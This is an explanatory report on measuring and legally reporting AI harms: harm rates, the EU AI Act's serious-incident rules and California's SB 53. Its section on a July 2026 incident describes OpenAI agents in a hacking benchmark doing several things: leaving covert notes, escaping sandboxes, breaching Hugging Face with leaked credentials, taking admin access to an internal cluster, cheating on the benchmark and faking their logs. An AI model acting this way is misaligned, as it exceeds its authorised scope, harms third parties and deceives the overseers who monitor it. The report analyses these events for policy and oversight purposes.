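*AI Harmonics*, which ranked types of harm in AIAAIC incidents, found severity most concentrated in political and physical harms and recommends dealing with those first. Because the ranking covers only recorded incidents, environmental damage that builds up over decades could be worse and still rank low.

### From counts to rates

Mengesha and colleagues propose measuring how often harm occurs relative to how often it could have occurred. They borrow the idea from epidemiology, where researchers compare cases of a disease with the population at risk. A count of incidents mixes three quantities, which can be written as:

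$$N = r \times E \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of recorded cases and *r* is the share of harmful cases that get recorded. *E* is exposure, the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred, and *h* is the harm per exposure. If *N* doubles, the systems may have become twice as harmful, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may be reporting twice the share of harmful cases.

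The method starts with a precise question that has four parts: a *subject*, an *opportunity* for harm, a *risk event* and a *timeframe*. For the benefits program, it could be: "Among benefit claims that the program checks, how many does it wrongly underpay per year?" The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers of evidence:

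| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, such as a register of vehicle crashes |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | Several sources each supply part of the answer, such as a census and a survey about scams |
| 3 | Asking experts for a plausible range | Public data can't support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstaining | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

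Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases provide a minimum estimate of the harm. Declining to give an estimate is also a finding because it identifies missing data.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure. The direction of change in this figure and in exposure determines the trajectory:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
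|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently, possibly regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |

If the data can't support either trend, the question is *unclassifiable*. A stable bias cancels out when two periods are compared, so the trend is still correct even if a database misses 99% of cases in both years. But a change in press coverage between the two years can still distort the trend.

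The trajectories don't show how much harm there is. A problem labeled "mitigating" can be large and growing, and the label is too favorable when harm per exposure is flat, because total harm then grows as fast as use.

### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on conversations between American users and AI chatbots over two periods, 2024 and 2025. The opportunity is a conversation in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage such thoughts or behavior.

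They first searched the databases for a minimum number of cases. A language model found two matching AIID records for 2024, both of individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms. The OpenAI statement and the chatbot assessment account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 cases that the 2025 records represent.

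AIM, which gathers news automatically, had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and four for 2025.

No public source had complete figures, so the team combined partial ones (tier 2):

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. Adjusting for ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI platforms gives about 34 million American chatbot users a week at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
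2. **Exposure.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every platform and month gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the team estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

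The size and even the direction of the trend depend on what is measured:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Cases those records stand for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIM cases after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated exposure | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
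| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | About 0.55 times |

People's exposure to chatbots rose and harm per conversation fell, so the classification is "Mitigating", with medium confidence. The total number of harmful conversations still grew.

To express the uncertainty, the team assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They chose these factors by rough judgement, and each resulting range is meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each result, treating trends close to zero as unclassifiable. Of the results, 58.6% were Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

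These percentages depend on treating the harm and exposure estimates as independent, but they are not, because the team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses. An error in the number of users would therefore affect both estimates equally and cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. The classification depends on the fall from 60% to 33%, which comes from one company's tests of its own models.

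Those tests used "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. Chatbots probably respond better in ordinary ones, so the estimate of 4 million may be too high. The improvement could still be real, but it may not extend to character-based chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The largest, Character.AI, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing such platforms separately.

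The yearly totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly number was back to about its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period. They add that a full analysis should subtract any harm the chatbots prevented.

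### Harm without a countable event

The method works least well for deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose whom they target and failed attacks often go unreported. In its other cases, the team could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. It could classify voice-clone fraud, but only by using the general population as a rough substitute for the people fraudsters had targeted. User numbers don't help either, since the victim of a deepfake need not use AI.

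For harm that is too diffuse or private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. In the case of the underpaid benefits, an auditor could use such data to recheck a random sample of claims and estimate the number of errors, even if no claimant had complained.

Loss of trust in news is harder to measure because it's unclear what would count as a risk event. A survey can show that fewer people trust newspapers, but not how much of the change is due to AI. Not every loss of trust is harmful either, since a reader who stops believing a site full of invented stories is better off. Some environmental harms also have no separate events, but a data centre's water use can be metered.

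Several other harms in AIAAIC's taxonomy have no event to count and no obvious quantity to measure. They include cultural dispossession, the loss of creativity and the concentration of power. A chilling effect consists partly of articles journalists decide not to write, and no database can record those articles.

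## The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires some companies to report their AI systems' failures to public authorities, because a company can learn of a failure long before any journalist does, and sometimes nobody else ever finds out. Companies only have to report a *serious incident*, which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm.

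Article 73 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that put them on the market, to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include tools that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and safety components of products such as lifts. Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is short. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official interpretation, though the final version may differ.

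| Harm | When it is serious, according to the draft |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes hospitalisation, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and psychological disease that stops someone functioning day to day |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, a threat to life or basic supplies, combined with damage that nobody can readily undo |
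| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property is no longer usable for its purpose; pollution or disruption of ecosystems |

One kind of harm is enough, and the definition does not rank the four.

The definition also has no intent element, so a provider's duty doesn't depend on whether anyone meant the harm or whether the AI system knowingly acted against its instructions. How people use the system still matters, because the draft covers only intended uses and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Malicious misuse is often easy to foresee, so it can be covered too.

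The draft is less clear about systems that cause harm while working as designed. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which seems to exclude them. But one of its examples is a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and so keeps cutting off poor areas. That system may be working as planned, so the Commission probably means to include such cases.

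The definition excludes near misses. If a lift's AI safety component lets it start with the doors open and a passenger steps back in time, the component has malfunctioned but has not led to harm. The rights category comes closest to an exception, because a company can break a rule against discrimination even if no one can show a loss.

### Severity as a switch

Under the AI Act, severity determines whether a provider has to report an incident, whereas the difference between a 2 and a 3 on MIT's five-point scale changes a statistic. The Act doesn't define an ordinary "incident" or require anyone to report one.

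Once an incident meets the threshold, the provider must report it, investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to respond with appropriate measures. The provider may not alter the system before telling the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include overwriting training data and modifying log files. This rule protects the kind of evidence whose loss Paeth and colleagues describe, but a provider whose system nearly killed someone has no such obligation under Article 73.

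The type of harm then determines the deadline. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, has three:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement";
- **10 days** if a person has died;
- **15 days** for any other serious incident.

Each deadline is a maximum, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. In the 15-day cases, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can file an incomplete report first. Under the draft, the provider should file even if it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption is irreversible.

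Providers have less time to report a wrecked substation than a death, so the reporting deadlines don't rank harms by severity. The deadline for infrastructure may be shorter because an infrastructure failure can keep hurting people while the provider investigates.

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. The draft's examples of such interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. The draft applies the two-day deadline to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident, so the category shortens the deadline for some serious incidents but does not extend the definition to other harms spread across society.

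"Irreversible" is a demanding condition too. The draft mentions equipment that takes years to replace, and records that nobody can reliably restore. Lemkin's successful rollback would have ruled out irreversibility, even if the Replit database had belonged to a power company. (The Act doesn't list coding agents as high-risk anyway.)

Other EU laws narrow Article 73 further. If the provider of a system for a listed high-risk use already has an equivalent reporting duty, it has to report only rights infringements under the AI Act. The draft concludes that this applies to AI in electricity, water and road traffic, because cybersecurity and resilience laws already require reports of disruptions there. But the draft also tells providers to treat irreversible disruptions reported under the cybersecurity law as serious AI incidents, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. For AI in medical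 devices, Article 73 also covers only rights infringements, and it does not apply to cars or aircraft. Counting deaths involving AI in the EU would therefore require combining reports from several regimes.

### How strong the causal link must be

The draft's test for causation resembles the one the AIID's editors use. An incident caused the harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the incident. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough, so the provider doesn't need proof.

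"Indirectly" mainly covers harm that results from a decision someone makes using an AI system's output. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. In another, a bank refuses a loan because of an incorrect credit score. The OECD, by contrast, also uses the word for deliberate misuse. The Commission's draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, so a bank clerk who misreads a correct score would probably not trigger a report.

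The Act and the AIID treat alleged harm differently. An AIID editor can open a record on the day a family sues over a death. Under Article 73, the provider judges whether its own system is reasonably likely to have caused the death, or whether there are grounds to suspect it did, and the provider has an obvious interest in finding no link. A provider that denies the link could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident.

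The draft form for these reports, *Reporting Template* (2025), asks for possible root causes in the final report. If the provider has concluded that the event was not reportable after all, it must explain why. These explanations could help researchers study how companies decide what to report, though they would exist only for events that a company initially reported.

### A biased credit score

Suppose a bank uses a high-risk credit-scoring system from a software company. The system treats postcode as a sign of risk. In a year, 5,000 people from mostly minority neighbourhoods apply for loans, and the bank refuses 45% of them. Without the postcode, it would have refused 30%. The bias therefore caused the bank to refuse 750 more people.

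The refused applicants can't tell whether the postcode made the difference. The bank refused 2,250 people from these neighbourhoods and would have refused 1,500 of them anyway, so there is a one in three chance that the postcode caused any given refusal. On these figures alone, an applicant couldn't show that the bias had more likely than not caused their refusal, although it certainly harmed the group as a whole. Somebody with access to the system could identify the 750 people refused because of their postcode by scoring every application again without it.

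Only the rights category could apply, because no one has died, no infrastructure has failed, and a refused loan doesn't damage property. The definition doesn't use the word "serious" for this category, but the European Commission reads it narrowly because Article 73 is about serious incidents. A single discriminatory refusal would not be enough. The draft doesn't specify how many people count as a "large scale", so it's unclear whether 750 would qualify. Its examples suggest that the incident should be reported, since they include a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

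If the case does qualify, the software company has 15 days to report it, or possibly only two if the same practice is harming people in at least three member states. But the deadline runs only from when someone becomes aware of the pattern, which requires comparing refusals across neighbourhoods. A company that never makes this comparison may never have anything to report. The software company has the primary duty to report, but the bank has the loan decisions needed for the comparison. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

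Discrimination by a hiring tool that rejects qualified women is also hard to detect, because each woman sees only her own rejection and only the employer or the provider can see them all. Mandatory reporting could in principle improve most on news-based databases in such cases, because companies have data that journalists lack. The Act requires companies to report a pattern they have found, but its incident rules do little to make them look for one.

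### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can power thousands of different products. Article 55 covers models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumes that Article 55 will apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, though estimates suggest that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

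These companies must track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Recital 115 of the Act mentions incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so an accident during a company's internal testing can count.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, the finished products, and not for the models inside them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, helps fill this gap. Its Commitment 9 sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for much the same harms as Article 73, and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

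The Commission published a matching form on 4 November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The information requested includes:

- a root-cause analysis;
- the model outputs that led, directly or indirectly, to the harm;
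- the inputs and other factors behind those outputs;
- any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around;
- related patterns from the company's monitoring, which may include data on near misses.

The information this form collects is much better evidence about misbehaviour than a news report or the OECD's checkboxes. After a deletion like Replit's, it could include the agent's inputs and commands, which outsiders rarely see. The form covers near misses only as background to an incident that has already crossed the threshold, so it collects nothing about near misses that no such incident follows.

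### What applies in December 2026

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. For high-risk systems, the EU postponed most of the rules around Article 73 but not the article itself.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 55: incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies |
| Article 73: incident reports on high-risk systems | Formally applies since 2 August 2026 |
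| Classification and requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and requirements for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made these changes. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Dates the regulation doesn't address stay the same, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* accordingly gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73.

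But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The most likely reading is that providers have a duty to report but no system yet legally counts as high-risk, though a court could conceivably disagree. The separate duty of organisations that use a system to tell its provider about a serious incident has also been postponed.

Older systems get a further exemption. If the credit-scoring system went on sale before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules would apply to it only if its design later changed significantly, so its provider might never have to report the 750 refusals. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

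### Who sees the reports

Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred, and that authority must notify the Commission. Under the Digital Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office instead, mainly when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

The public has no right to see serious incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports on high-risk and general-purpose AI go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The AI Office must publish its formal non-compliance decisions about the AI systems it supervises, including the company's name, so an incident that ends in a fine may become public. Otherwise, researchers depend on companies to disclose incidents voluntarily.

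Even the regulator may have incomplete information about incidents. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It probably would not have asked if the reports it already had answered those questions.

### Is the threshold too high?

The Commission argues that a high threshold filters out reports that need no action. Misclassifications and brief outages happen constantly, and an authority that received a notice about each one could miss the report of a death. Reporting them all would also burden companies, especially those that already report to cybersecurity, data-protection or financial regulators.

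Legal certainty also matters. A company needs to know when it is breaking the law, and it is easier to recognise a death than to decide whether an error almost caused one. But the existing definition isn't very clear either. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of its vague and undefined terms, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies applying the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. Specialists have already disagreed about a prominent case. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that OpenAI had to notify the EU of the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the same incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

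One argument against the threshold, made by Mengesha and colleagues, is that it excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Likely examples include large financial losses without property damage and diffuse harms such as loss of trust in news.

The definition also makes reporting depend on luck. A lift fault is reportable if it kills the passenger but not if the passenger steps back in time, although the near miss may be easier to investigate. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Misbehaviour without serious harm is excluded for the same reason. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) discusses a case of misbehaviour at OpenAI, involving a wiki, that did not meet the Act's threshold for a serious incident.

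The argument about burden is strongest for high-risk systems, because their providers include many small companies and the systems make many everyday errors. It is much weaker for the few companies that build the most capable models. They can afford to keep detailed logs, and the Commission's form shows that it already expects them to have data on near misses. Requiring that data only after someone has been seriously harmed saves these companies little work and deprives the AI Office of early warnings.

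## California's critical safety incident and the Hugging Face breach

California also requires AI companies to report incidents, but only if they develop the largest models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Their developers must report any *critical safety incident*, which includes one kind of misbehaviour that need not harm anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI repository Hugging Face during a test, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

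### Four ways to qualify

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of four descriptions:

| Category | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" comes true | Harm from that risk |
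| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's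 share price doesn't count. Diffuse harm, such as a billion dollars lost through millions of small errors, is excluded because it doesn't come from a single incident.

The reporting thresholds produce odd results. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone gets a minor burn, the developer must report the incident, but if the escaped model destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the developer must report it only if the deception category applies.

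The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to Cal OES requires far less information than the EU's form for general-purpose models: only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

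Members of the public can also submit reports, through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Companies' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, so researchers may learn how many incidents it reviewed but little about any of them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

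### What counts as evidence of deception

The deception category is unusual in a reporting law because it depends on attributing intent to the AI. The statute limits the category to cases where the model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around controls or monitoring, so evidence that a model knowingly broke a rule isn't enough. For example, an agent that reads an instruction to leave a database alone and then openly deletes it has defied but not deceived its developer.

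A developer would therefore need evidence of what the model had been told, how it created a false impression, and for what purpose. An altered activity log is useful evidence, but an agent could have altered it as a side effect of tidying up files. Written reasoning in which the model plans to hide from a monitor would help explain the alteration, but without a matching action, the model may never have acted on the plan. The strongest evidence would include both the plan and a matching action, and show that the deception affected a control or a monitor.

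Even clear deception doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident if it occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception makes sense because laboratories test whether their models will lie, and the state has little use for a report each time a model does. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify how large the increase must be.

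Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that this is backwards, because often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the public faces a greater risk, without the information an incident report is supposed to provide.

### The same definition in New York

Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

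The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The amendment replaced this with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Lawmakers dropped a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

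New York's law is still stricter in some respects. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, which predates the final text, lists the law's reporting deadline as 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, which could settle some of the definition's ambiguities sooner than a court would.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it can decide what safeguards they need. In this case it used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access.

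According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, during training in May. Agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving each other notes in an internal software service, and some of the agents reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't realise how significant it was. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the notes, and restarted the tests.

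By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had set up a new message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents divided up the work and began looking for answers on outside services. They found Hugging Face login credentials that had been left exposed online, combined them with previously unknown security flaws, and by 12 July were running commands on dozens of the company's servers. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

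Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the benchmark also checks how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, though the company didn't yet know whose it was. A security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the attackers. Hugging Face then published a 23-page post-mortem.

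The breach did limited damage. The agents obtained some internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. The blogger harmoniousdiscourse, drawing on the post-mortem, writes in *The Courtesy Regime* that the only customer data the agents touched were five datasets related to the benchmark. OpenAI adds that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, took control of a customer's application running on Modal, another AI platform, and used four accounts on four other services. It says none of its own customers' data was affected.

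### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". These statements give the official conclusion without applying the law's definition of a critical safety incident to the breach.

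Arnold and Llerena rule out three of the categories. The weights and loss-of-control categories both require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt, so neither applies even though OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models. The damage was also far below $1 billion, so no catastrophe had occurred.

The deception category is much less clear. Only the last row of the table below is an official position. The other rows are commentators' readings, or inferences with no legal standing drawn from the statute and the published facts.

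| Condition | Relevant facts | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Possible, according to Arnold and Llerena in July; probable after later evidence (inference) |
| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got around their isolation, but why they faked the logs matters | Open (inference) |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception | Arguably met, according to Arnold and Llerena; not met, according to KQED |
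| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Autonomous attack on another company, with limited damage | The hardest condition to meet, according to Arnold and Llerena |
| Whole definition | | Below the threshold, according to Cal OES |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its full report and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent one. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their own logs. Snow had given the state's view 16 days before these reports came out. If the breach qualified as a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the reporting deadline was 4 August, about three weeks before the public saw the best evidence of deception.

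The agents' written reasoning also shows that some knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." This is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession because the agent wrote it during the attack, not afterwards. But the statute doesn't require anyone to report that an agent knowingly disobeyed. OpenAI also wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests, so the agents had less monitoring to deceive than they would have elsewhere.

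Attributing a single intention to all the agents would be misleading. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. But the statute refers to a "model" that deceives, and all these agents were copies of a few models, so on an ordinary reading, deception by some copies would be enough.

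KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exception covers evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill. The first secret messages also appeared in training, which wasn't an evaluation.

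The remaining possible basis is catastrophic risk, whose statutory definition includes cyberattacks without human oversight and evading a developer's control. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot". However, the agents were seeking test answers, and their actions were far from killing 50 people. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this benchmark more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about internal research, where OpenAI had left those protections out. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but the statute's text does not require it.

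OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A mandatory report to Cal OES would have filled few of these gaps, since a short description would have met the requirement.

### What OpenAI told the EU

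OpenAI did file a serious incident report with the EU, and this breach is the case on which Hennis disagrees with Bastians and Herbosch.

The EU has no equivalent of the deception category, so the breach would be a serious incident under the AI Act itself only if it led to one of the four kinds of harm in the Act's definition. The assessment here is again inference, not an official finding. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Even if it were, the company repaired its systems, so the disruption wasn't irreversible. Serious harm to property is doubtful, because the servers were usable again after the rebuild. The best argument for a serious incident is probably that the agents infringed people's data-protection rights, but this depends on whether the private data they took included personal data, and about how many people.

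The Code of Practice fits the case better, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Counting from that date, a report would have been due by 25 July.

The same breach therefore led to a report in the EU's confidential files, at least three entries in the OECD's public monitor and possibly no record in California. Differences in incident totals across these sources would reflect their rules for recording incidents more than the behavior of AI systems.

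### Calls for a broader law

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A year earlier, in a letter about the state's approach to AI regulation, OpenAI (2025) had asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California's rules had held back its aerospace industry. It now wanted the law to set stricter cybersecurity rules for the whole of development and to make companies monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious misbehaviour, such as hacking or reading confidential data.

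These changes would address what went wrong in July much more directly than the present definition does. They would also suit OpenAI, because smaller competitors may find such safeguards harder to afford, according to one technology executive interviewed for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That doesn't make monitoring a bad idea, but it is a reason to look carefully at who has to comply.

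State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener said people had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that the critics "were wrong".

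Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it focused only on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. When he signed the narrower SB 53, his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented it as a way to protect the public while letting innovation continue. The statute mentions the need to avoid burdening smaller companies. The European Commission's argument that minor reports could bury urgent ones also applies to an emergency office. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the federal government would be a better regulator.

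The argument about burden would be more persuasive if the reports were long or many companies had to write them. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting threshold to the work involved. Companies would send brief reports about a wide range of events, including unexpected capabilities and security failures, and detailed reports only about the most serious ones. Their rule would also cover the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt. Under it, OpenAI would have had to report the breach without first deciding whether its agents had been deceptive.

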